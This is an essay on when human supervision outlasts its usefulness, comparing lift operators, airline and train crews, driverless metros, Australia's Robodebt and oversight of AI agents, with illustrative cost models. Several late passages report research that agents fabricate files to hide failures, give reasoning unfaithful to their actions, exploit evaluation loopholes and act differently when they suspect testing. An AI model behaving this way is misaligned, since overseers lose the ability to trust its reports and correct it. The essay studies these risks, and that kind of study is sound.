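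By 1963, a lift operator in an ordinary office building was probably an unnecessary expense, so many buildings kept operators ten or fifteen years after they stopped being useful. The practice didn't last longer partly because each owner could switch to automatic lifts without waiting for others. A lift doesn't have to match the one next door, and the owner who paid the operator's wages also kept the savings.

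### The third cockpit seat, and the second

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines and electrical systems. The DC-9, a jet that needed only two pilots, entered service in 1965, but the main American pilots' union wanted a third crew member on the larger aircraft that manufacturers were designing in the late 1970s. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. It concluded that a third crew member wouldn't make the new aircraft safer, and the union, which had agreed to accept the result, dropped its demand.

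The third seat therefore lasted about sixteen years after the first two-pilot jets appeared, and ended in new aircraft when both sides accepted an outside verdict. Airlines kept flying older aircraft with an engineer's panel into the 2000s because paying the engineer was cheaper than rebuilding the cockpit. The third seat was probably the worse arrangement by 1981, because two-pilot airliners have had a good safety record since then, though other improvements to aircraft contributed to that record.

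The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since studied whether to remove the second pilot, either only during cruise, while the other pilot rests, or for the whole flight. The research included a risk assessment by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, "an equivalent level of safety" to two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency would first need to see better ways to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and automate safety functions, according to Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations*.

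EASA found that nobody can yet show that one pilot is as safe as two, not that one pilot is less safe. In aviation, whoever wants a change has to prove it is safe, and flight records alone could hardly do that. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in every 5 million. Single-pilot flights would have to complete about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. No regulator would allow that many flights as a test, so the evidence has to come from simulators, health data and small steps toward single-pilot flying.

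A paper by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, lists fatigue, heavy workload, security, the pilot's sudden incapacity and errors that nobody else catches among the risks of flying with one pilot, and doubts that anyone could ever reduce them to a tolerable level. Pilots have jobs to protect, just as airlines have salaries to save, but one of the federation's arguments doesn't depend on its interests. Airlines could use the new automation to help two pilots instead of replacing one. If a better cockpit made one pilot as safe as two are today, two pilots in that cockpit might be safer still, and the safety standard for removing one would rise as the technology improved.

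On present evidence, the requirement for a second pilot isn't locked in, because nobody has shown that a better alternative exists. It could become locked in later. A manufacturer would have to spend heavily on a single-pilot cockpit before knowing whether regulators would accept it, so a workable design might never be tested.

### Crews on freight trains

American freight railways reduced their crews from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal rule set a minimum, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Some railways then began running trains with one-person crews. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its crude oil exploded, killing 47 people.

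The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. An appeals court struck down that decision in 2021. The judges reasoned that the FRA had in effect approved one-person crews nationwide, and that the lack of data didn't support doing that either. The FRA adopted a two-person minimum in 2024.

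The rule has exceptions. The largest railways can use one person if they submit a detailed risk assessment, go through 60 days of public comment, and convince the FRA that the operation will be "as safe or safer" than with two. They must then report safety data every year. Smaller railways can keep one-person operations they had run for at least two years. After notifying the FRA, they can also start new ones that carry no hazardous materials.

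On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an agency may regulate without conclusive statistics. It pointed to trains that now reach nearly three miles, and to a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. Judge Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA was relying on substantially the same evidence it had found insufficient in 2019 and had ignored the railways' labour costs. She added that Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Quebec disaster.

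The rule also has political support. Reuters links it to organised labour's campaign after the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, although the FRA had proposed it the year before. The Trump administration defended its predecessor's rule in court, and the engineers' union BLET thanked it for doing so. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to write two-person crews into a transport bill, as the president sought union support before the midterm elections (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). In July the senator who chairs the committee responsible for highways was leaning against attaching the measure to a temporary extension of existing law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). Congress passed an extension in early September to give itself more time to negotiate a long-term bill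 (Jeans-Gail, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*, 2026).

At that point, two-person crews depended on an agency rule, which a later administration could try to withdraw, as the FRA did in 2019. A statute would be harder to repeal.

It isn't clear that having a second crew member is the worse arrangement. The FRA had no rule in 2019 because of the same gap in the data, but it made one in 2024 despite the gap. The exceptions may help close it, because they let some one-person trains keep running and require reports from the largest operators that win approval. But data from a short rural line without hazardous cargo would show little about a three-mile train, and the railways that run the longest trains need permission to use one-person crews before they can collect the evidence that would support their request.

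### Metros without drivers

Driverless metros have run since 1981. At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the public transport association UITP. These lines made up 11% of the world's metro length.

The share is still low after four decades because old lines are harder to automate than new ones. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a company that operates metros, calls driverless operation "increasingly the baseline choice" for new lines. On an old line, engineers have to automate without disrupting the service, and staff have to move to new roles.

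*Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarises a business case, leaked to the drivers' union, which found that savings over the life of the equipment wouldn't repay the high initial cost of converting to driverless trains. The major benefit of upgrading a line came from conventional automatic train operation, which keeps a person on board. Passengers would also benefit from platform doors, but London could install those without removing the driver. In 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said driverless trains would cost billions of pounds per line and that the work should stop (Time Out's *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024)).

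London keeps its train drivers because converting existing lines would be expensive, much as a firm keeps its clerks when a rebuild would cost $1 million. A city building a new network would often choose driverless trains, but London is probably right to keep its drivers until the equipment needs replacing anyway. According to NRI Digital, London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, but its trains still carry a trained member of staff who checks tickets, helps passengers and takes control in an emergency.

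On New York's subway, the main obstacle to one-person operation is the union's contract, which requires a conductor as well as a driver on most trains (My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews*). One-person operation is the norm for most of the world's subways, according to Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025), and New York has used it on some services since 2005. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to put the two-person requirement into law.

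Governor Hochul vetoed the bill that December because it would cost up to $10 million a year and limit the benefit of new trains and signals. One group of opponents had compared the bill to requiring an operator in every lift, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025). The veto left the second crew member in place under a contract, which the two sides can renegotiate when it expires, whereas the legislature would have had to repeal a law. Experience elsewhere suggests that New York's arrangement costs more and is not much safer, though that comparison depends on how closely its lines resemble those in other cities.

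### A treaty that required a driver

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Read literally, that would keep a person in every car in the countries that joined it. In 2022 its members added an article that keeps the requirement but changes what satisfies it. According to an explanatory memorandum from the United Nations, the article works by "deeming" the requirement met while an automated driving system is in control, provided that the system complies with national technical rules and traffic law. The definitions in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) require the system to be able to steer, brake, watch the road and respond to traffic "on a sustained basis".

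The change was quick for a treaty. A UN working group adopted the text in September 2020, a month before Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, and the amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*. The UK government (2021) thought the convention was already flexible enough and the amendment merely clarified it. The United States, where driverless taxis began, had never joined the convention. A rule that looked like a strict mandate for human drivers therefore seems to have delayed very little.

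National and local rules matter more, because the amendment lets each country decide whether a person must sit in the car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for journeys without a responsible driver, while New York City required a trained specialist behind the wheel when it gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025. The United Nations has adopted its first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, and these could make national rules more alike.

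Waymo's good claims record doesn't show whether an attentive safety driver would make its cars even safer, so it is hard to judge whether requiring one is the worse arrangement. The requirement may be a sensible stage during testing. It might count as lock-in if a city kept it for years after the cars had shown they didn't need it, perhaps because taxi drivers or other groups had come to rely on it.

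### Robodebt

Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software applied fixed rules, did not learn, and was much less flexible than an AI agent, but it put consequential decisions into effect without a person checking them.

Staff had previously looked into mismatches between the income people reported to the welfare office and the income in their tax records. The scheme instead relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen when she earned nothing. She then appears to owe money for benefits she was entitled to,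 unless she can find old payslips that prove otherwise.

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of victims, at more than 500,000.

In early 2015, before the Robodebt scheme began, Australia's social services department told the department designing it that the law might have to change first. The Royal Commission later found that the proposal sent to cabinet was misleading (LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). By the end of 2016 the public was criticising the scheme heavily, according to the financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Tribunals also ruled repeatedly against income averaging, but the scheme continued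 for almost three more years (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The Federal Court found averaging unlawful in 2019, according to SBS, and the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. The Conversation reported that staff now had to look for "additional proof".

The people who ran the scheme didn't bear the consequences of its mistakes. The average debt was at most about A$4,300, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt while the software kept producing others. Stopping also became more expensive over time. If the government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it might have to repay what it had already collected, and that total grew by about A$33 million a month. This would have given officials a reason to keep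 going even when the software was easy to switch off, though it's an inference that it discouraged them from stopping.

Robodebt is the clearest case here of an arrangement that lasted although a better one was available, one the department had used before. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is only partly right, because a clerk who had to apply the averaging formula would have produced the same false debts. The Commission also criticised the system for having no way to depart from its fixed rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A clerk would have helped if she had the time to ask for payslips and the authority to drop the case.

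### What held the arrangements in place

| Arrangement | How long it lasted once the alternative worked | What ended it | Was it the worse one by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in office lifts | 10 to 15 years in many buildings | Complete automatic systems, after a costly strike | Probably |
| Flight engineers | About 16 years in new designs, longer in old aircraft | A task force that both sides accepted | Probably |
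| Second airline pilot | Nobody has shown that the alternative works | Still in place | No, on present evidence |
| Second crew member on US freight trains | Unknown | Still in place, with exceptions | Unknown |
| Drivers on old metro lines | More than 40 years | Still in place on most | For new lines often, for old ones often not |
| Treaty requirement of a driver | About two years | An amendment | It probably blocked little |
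| Robodebt without human checks | Over four years, almost three of them under heavy criticism | A court defeat | Yes |

Seven arrangements from five fields are too few to estimate how often early choices become locked in. They are well known partly because people fought over them, and jobs that disappeared without a dispute leave less of a record. The dates are also debatable, and starting the lift case in 1889 instead of 1950 would make it about 60 years longer.

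In several of these cases, the change came with new equipment. Airlines removed the flight engineer when they bought new aircraft, cities build new metro lines without drivers but keep drivers on old ones, and lift operators left as owners installed new systems. Old arrangements like these can persist for decades without anyone making a mistake, because waiting for equipment to wear out is cheaper than replacing it early.

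Where equipment wasn't the obstacle, the burden of proof mattered. EASA and the FRA both ask for evidence that a smaller crew would be as safe, so the second crew member stays when data is missing. Robodebt asked welfare recipients to prove that the software was wrong, so people without payslips were left with their debts. Both rules can be reasonable, but under each, a lack of evidence preserves the existing arrangement.

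### Why AI agents may be different

Software changes faster than lifts or aircraft. New York lost 25,000 lift operators over thirteen years, while Anthropic replaced the default in its coding agent for most of its plans within months. An arrangement that depends only on a setting could therefore disappear, or return, much sooner than the physical cases suggest. Robodebt is a reason for caution, because the department could have changed its software long before it was willing to.

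One agent product can also work in many trades. A single task force could settle the question of the flight engineer because it involved one job, one main union and one regulator. No equivalent body could settle how closely people should supervise an agent that pays invoices, edits code and drafts insurance letters. Trades with strong unions or licences might keep their reviewers while others lose theirs almost unnoticed. A fault in a widely used agent could appear in all of those trades at once, which would be more damaging than a fault in one make of lift but also harder to ignore.

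The machines in the older cases stayed the same long enough for someone to judge them. The 1981 task force examined particular aircraft, and its conclusion was still useful when airlines flew those aircraft twenty years later. But a provider may replace the model inside an AI agent several times a year, so a finding about whether the agent needs a reviewer could be out of date before a regulator finished acting on it.

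## Is one mistake harder to undo, and can the choice be kept open?

Providers change their agents so often that firms and regulators will sometimes make the wrong choice about human supervision, however carefully they study it, so it matters which mistake costs more to correct. A firm that keeps reviewers it doesn't need pays for unnecessary work, but if it wrongly lets them go, it suffers losses a person would have stopped and then has to find people who can still do the job.

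### Why autonomy could be hard to leave

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that people would struggle to take back control, though it focuses more on whole societies than on individual workplaces. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its citizens, and an employer that needs workers has to pay them, which gives them money to spend. If AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken, and people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever seized power.

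Suppose two freight brokers compete for the same customers. One lets its agent quote a price in seconds, and the other has a person approve each quote, which takes an hour. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms like the second to lose business until they stop requiring approval or close. Bringing people back also costs more than their wages, because human work carries payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

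Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, so skilled people can become scarce before any agent does the task well. Firms that profit from autonomy can also use their money to influence law and public opinion in its favour, much as a licensed profession defends a rule that its members must do certain work.

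Competition can also help a firm return to supervision. If unattended agents are the worse choice, they lose money, and a broker that restores careful approval should gain on its rivals. A bad autonomous arrangement survives competition mainly when someone else bears the losses, or when the losses are rare and late. A broker that pays for reviewers every year to prevent a fraud that happens once in twenty years may go out of business before the fraud occurs.

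Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that pushes society further towards AI. He expects people to organise against AI, and cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812. The workers whose jobs AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, which weakens the precedent. He also imagines workers whose livelihoods depend on AI forming a bloc to defend it, so political conflict could entrench either human supervision or full autonomy.

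Jedlička's other objection seems stronger. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. If some countries kept their reviewers, firms elsewhere could still hire or learn from them, and the countries' results could be compared. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries that hold back may fall behind economically, so those with the most reviewers might have the least influence. Neither paper tests its prediction with data.

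### Why supervision could be hard to leave

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how a rule could preserve the wrong kind of supervision. They warn that regulation can "prematurely freeze business models, forms of organization, product categories". One of their examples is a law that classifies decisions as either fully automated or not.

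Suppose a lender wants one person to examine 5% of its loan decisions closely, while software halts lending whenever the error rate passes a limit. Under such a law, the other 95% of decisions count as fully automated, so the lender has the same legal burden as a lender with no oversight. It could avoid that burden by paying someone to click "approve" on every loan. The law would encourage nominal oversight over a method that might catch more errors.

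Narayanan and Kapoor also object to rules that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk. Tasks within a field range from refusing a claim to reading a scanned form, and AI will create tasks that no legislator has thought of. A firm might have to keep a person on form-reading because the law groups it with refusing claims.

Such rules can last because repeal would cost a few people a lot and give many people only a little each. Suppose a law keeps 5,000 reviewers employed at $60,000 a year, or $300 million in total, even though they no longer prevent any errors. If repeal would save each of 10 million patients $40 a year, patients would gain $400 million in total. But few patients would write to a legislator over $40, and every reviewer would fight for her salary. California's law on medical-necessity decisions also has defenders with much to lose from repeal, although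 it may well be worth keeping.

Restrictions do sometimes end. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government used export controls to limit encryption software, and how court rulings and executive action eventually reversed them. Businesses and programmers badly wanted that change. A rule that burdens many people slightly has no such committed opponents, unless an AI provider opposes it.

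Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while a government that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They call this the "evidence dilemma". An early oversight rule therefore makes more sense for a task where the first disaster would be severe than for one where a few years of ordinary mistakes would be tolerable.

### Would firms keep control anyway?

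Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to pay to keep people in control of AI agents, because a poorly controlled agent would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without really reviewing them or the firm loses to a less cautious competitor. But they see many options between approving everything and controlling nothing. A firm can audit an agent's past work, monitor it live, restrict what it can reach, make its actions reversible, and install automatic stops that trigger at set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does.

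Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for a lax attitude to safety, and Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and Waymo started earlier than the others.

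They give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies competed to recommend ever more engaging content, and market forces did little to restrain them. They explain that a car crash is easy to trace to the carmaker, while researchers still dispute which harms social media has caused.

This difference seems to decide where their prediction holds. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the loss appears in the firm's own accounts, so the firm has a reason to improve its controls. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant rarely learns why and the employer never meets the person it should have hired. Robodebt's costs also fell on outsiders. Without a law, firms will probably control their bill-paying agents well and their hiring software less well.

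Much of the control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also be possible if agents acted autonomously, because an audit next month doesn't stop an agent from making a payment today. The history of Claude Code fits their account fairly well, since an automatic reviewer replaced approval of every command.

Their view also assumes that ordinary engineering can keep AI under control. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that control will take technical breakthroughs. If so, a firm could pay for audits in good faith and still miss what its agent was doing.

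### What each wrong start could cost

To compare the two cases with invented figures, let *q* be the chance that autonomy will turn out better for some task. Suppose that either wrong start causes a loss of 10 before anyone notices, and that bringing reviewers back adds a loss of 30, while removing them adds 5.

A firm that starts supervised is wrong with probability *q*. It then loses 10 and pays 5 to switch, so its expected loss is 15*q*. A firm that starts autonomous is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. It loses 10 and pays 30, so its expected loss is 40(1 − *q*). Starting supervised has the lower expected loss when

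15*q* < 40(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is below about 0.73. At even odds, the supervised start has an expected loss of 7.5 and the autonomous start 20. The firm should therefore start with reviewers even if it thinks autonomy is somewhat more likely to turn out better.

Now suppose a statute requires the reviewers, and having to change it raises the cost of removing them from 5 to 60. The supervised start then has an expected loss of 70*q*, and the threshold falls to about 0.36. At even odds, the expected loss is 35 for the supervised start and 20 for the autonomous start.

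If *B* is the cost of bringing reviewers back and *R* is the cost of removing them, the threshold is (10 + *B*) / (20 + *B* + *R*). It varies widely depending on these two costs.

| Situation | Cost of bringing reviewers back | Cost of removing them | Start supervised if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers could return from other jobs in the firm | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| The firm's reviewers would have left | 30 | 5 | 0.73 |
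| The whole industry would have lost its reviewers | 90 | 5 | 0.87 |
| A statute would protect the reviewers | 30 | 60 | 0.36 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table does show that neither mistake is harder to undo in general. Supervision that depends on a setting or a habit is easy to end, but a law can make it hard to end. Autonomy is easy to reverse while the reviewers are still around and becomes harder to reverse as they retire, so when the decision is made also matters.

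The calculation assumes that a firm always switches once it learns it chose wrongly. If autonomy were worth only 40 more over the remaining years, a firm facing a removal cost of 60 would keep its reviewers and lose the 40. The threshold would then be about 0.44.

It also assumes that reviewers in the supervised arrangement really review. If they slip into approving by reflex and supervision proves better, the firm that chose supervision still loses 10 before anyone notices, then pays perhaps 20 to retrain its staff. At even odds its expected loss is 22.5, compared with 20 for starting autonomous. A supervised start is safer only if the firm keeps the supervision working.

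### How far should autonomy go?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that agents able to write and run their own new code are too dangerous to build. They rank systems on five levels, from models that only process text to these fully autonomous agents, and assess how fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as people give up more control. They find that privacy, security and safety get steadily worse, while efficiency and helpfulness can improve or suffer. They see no clear benefit from the highest level and recommend "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control.

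The paper cites a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way, and bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example is good evidence for keeping people between a sensor and a nuclear weapon, but it offers little evidence about tasks where a mistake costs a few thousand dollars. The paper relies on existing research, news reports and product descriptions, and it doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

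Their top level also doesn't correspond to working without supervision. An agent that pays invoices unattended, using only the tools its developers gave it, falls below that level, while an agent that writes its own scripts could reach it even if a person approved each one. Agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, so a ban at this level would be much harder to introduce today than in early 2025.

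They are more concerned that an agent free to run any code might override the people who are supposed to stop it. In the example, that would greatly raise the cost of bringing people back. If the cost were 1,000 instead of 30, a firm should start supervised unless it was more than 98% sure that autonomy was better. People disagree about whether any current agent poses this risk, but the calculation shows why those who take it seriously aren't persuaded by savings on clerks.

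The heads of AI companies had a related argument in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. The report described people inside Anthropic who believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

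Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He doesn't want AI to govern, but he argued that giving it more freedom in tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software is clearly desirable in many cases, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which republished Axios's account. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself. All three companies sell AI, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees this question.

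Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug, which regulators can test before anyone takes it. It is harder to apply inside a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. Deciding whether a particular person owes a welfare debt is a task, and Robodebt did it hundreds of thousands of times. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such tasks could accumulate until AI writes, explains and applies the laws, even though politicians still formally decide. Someone who accepts their argument would want to limit how many of these tasks a government can delegate, as well as ban AI rulers.

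If people only watch an agent, they depend on being able to see what it is doing. In their 2026 paper on overseers, Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. They also cite research that found agents concealing failures, for instance by fabricating files. They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could hide its problems there.

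Such behaviour weakens the case for relying on a person to monitor the agent, but it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for autonomy. A firm could respond by again requiring human approval for the riskiest actions, because a person can examine a proposed bank transfer without knowing how the agent arrived at it. If agents became harder to understand as they improved, adding supervision later could cost more than adding it now.

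### Paying to keep the choice open

*Radical Optionality*, an essay published by LawAI, recommends that governments avoid regulating AI too heavily now while they build the ability to regulate it competently later. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that some government oversight is inevitable. Governments could train inspectors and collect data before writing strict rules, much as a firm could keep people who know how to judge an invoice.

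If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, firms left free while the government prepares will drift towards autonomy, and few reviewers may be left by the time inspectors arrive. Measurement could reveal this drift early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what share of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A firm might hold large payments for a day so that it can cancel them, or keep backups that its agent can't delete. In the earlier example, if such measures cut the loss incurred before anyone notices from 10 to 4, they would reduce the expected loss by 3 at even odds, whichever way the firm had started. Resilience is useful even to people who disagree completely about *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has a poor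 record of investing in it, because it requires many agencies to work together.

### Rules that expire

A legislature can write an end date into an oversight rule, so that the rule lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. The rule's supporters then have to argue for keeping it, whereas the review clauses in the EU AI Act require a report and leave the rule in force. A legislature can also put an end date on a permission to run agents unattended, and supporters of the permission would then have to show that it had worked.

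Suppose the statute in the example has an expiry date. If it lapses, the cost of removing reviewers falls back to 5. If legislators renew it even though autonomy has proved better, the cost stays at 60. When supervision and autonomy are equally likely to prove better, starting with required supervision still has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of such a mistaken renewal is below about 45%.

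Legislators readily renew laws that are due to expire. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and it let the other two lapse only in 2020. Supporters would say that Congress had reviewed the powers and found them useful, so renewal doesn't prove lock-in. But an end date doesn't guarantee a fresh decision.

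An expiry date could also let a useful safeguard lapse because a legislature was deadlocked over something else. Firms may do the minimum instead of investing in good review if the requirement could end in three years. A longer period, with trial results due before the vote, would reduce both problems but leave a bad rule in force for longer.

### Permits that widen in stages

A staged permit lets an agent act alone only after it has performed well under supervision. In January 2026 Utah agreed to relax its usual rules temporarily so that software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The list left out some riskier drugs, such as painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software would renew that class by itself and pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

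The design's strengths are that renewing a prescription is less risky than writing a new one, and that the early reviews create a record of what the doctors would have changed. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Even if the doctors found no harmful errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 renewals without a harmful error. Regulators would also need to know how often doctors make harmful mistakes with the same renewals, to tell whether a rate of 0.5%, for example, is better or worse.

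An agent may also behave differently once nobody is checking. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Doctors could guard against this by continuing to check a random sample of cases after the software starts to act alone, without revealing to it which cases they will check.

Staged permits usually specify how an agent gains freedom, and they could specify just as precisely how it loses that freedom. A permit might require doctors to go back to reviewing decisions before they take effect if the error rate in a sample exceeds a set limit, or if the provider replaces the underlying model. The reversal has to be practical as well as legal. If a pharmacy chain had already dismissed the people who used to handle prescription renewals, regulators would hesitate to enforce the requirement.

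### Running both arrangements at once

A firm can also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by assigning some of its work at random to supervised agents and the rest to unattended ones. This gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next, because fraud, prices and the agents change between years. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that a health service can do this on a large scale.

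The main obstacle to measuring whether human review prevents errors is the number of payments required. Suppose unattended agents make a costly error in one payment per 1,000, and careful review would halve that rate. A firm would need about 47,000 reviewed payments and 47,000 unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm that pays 1,500 invoices a day would have enough in about three months, but one that pays 200 a day would need almost two years, and its provider would probably have changed the agent by then. Smaller firms would have to pool their results through an insurer or a trade association.

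No feasible trial would reveal much about a fraud that happens once in fifty years. Fraudsters might also behave differently if they knew that every payment, and not just half, went out unchecked. A trial can also weaken the arrangement it is testing, because clerks who review some payments and leave others to the agent may lose practice, as the Polish doctors may have done.

Randomized trials are harder to justify when the cases are decisions about people. A loan applicant in the unsupervised group could fairly ask why chance decided whether a person read their file. A lender could partly answer this objection by guaranteeing human review to anyone who asks, but that would make the two groups more alike and any difference between them harder to detect.

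### Practice without AI, and software for both modes

Having a few people regularly do the work by hand keeps down the cost of returning to supervision. Suppose a firm starts autonomous but spends 3 on this practice, which cuts the cost of bringing reviewers back from 30 to 10. If there is a 70% chance that autonomy is better, the expected loss is 10.5 from starting supervised, 12 from starting autonomous without practice, and 9 from starting autonomous with practice, including the 3. On these figures, the firm should start autonomous if it pays for practice, and supervised if it doesn't.

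Work that keeps people in practice can also serve as a trial. If a firm sent a random 5% of its invoices to clerks who couldn't see the agent's proposals, it would keep staff who can recognise a forgery and could compare their decisions with the agent's.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and people may resist it. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. They suggest letting reviewers decide whether and when to see the agent's answer. This may feel less like an obstacle, but a tired reviewer could ask for the answer every time. Competition is a more serious problem, because a rival that skips the practice saves the 3 every time and loses nothing until something goes wrong. An insurer or regulator could remove that advantage by making practice a condition of unattended use, but that requirement could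 outlast its purpose.

Software can also make it easier to switch between human approval and unattended operation. Google's payments protocol already supports both modes, and a firm could build its own systems the same way, with one place to set which actions need approval, as Cheng and Cheng propose. Supporting both modes costs more at the start, and a mode that nobody uses tends to break unnoticed as the software around it changes. A firm that runs unattended could switch approvals back on for one day a month to find out whether its software still waits for an answer and whether anyone on the staff still knows what to check.
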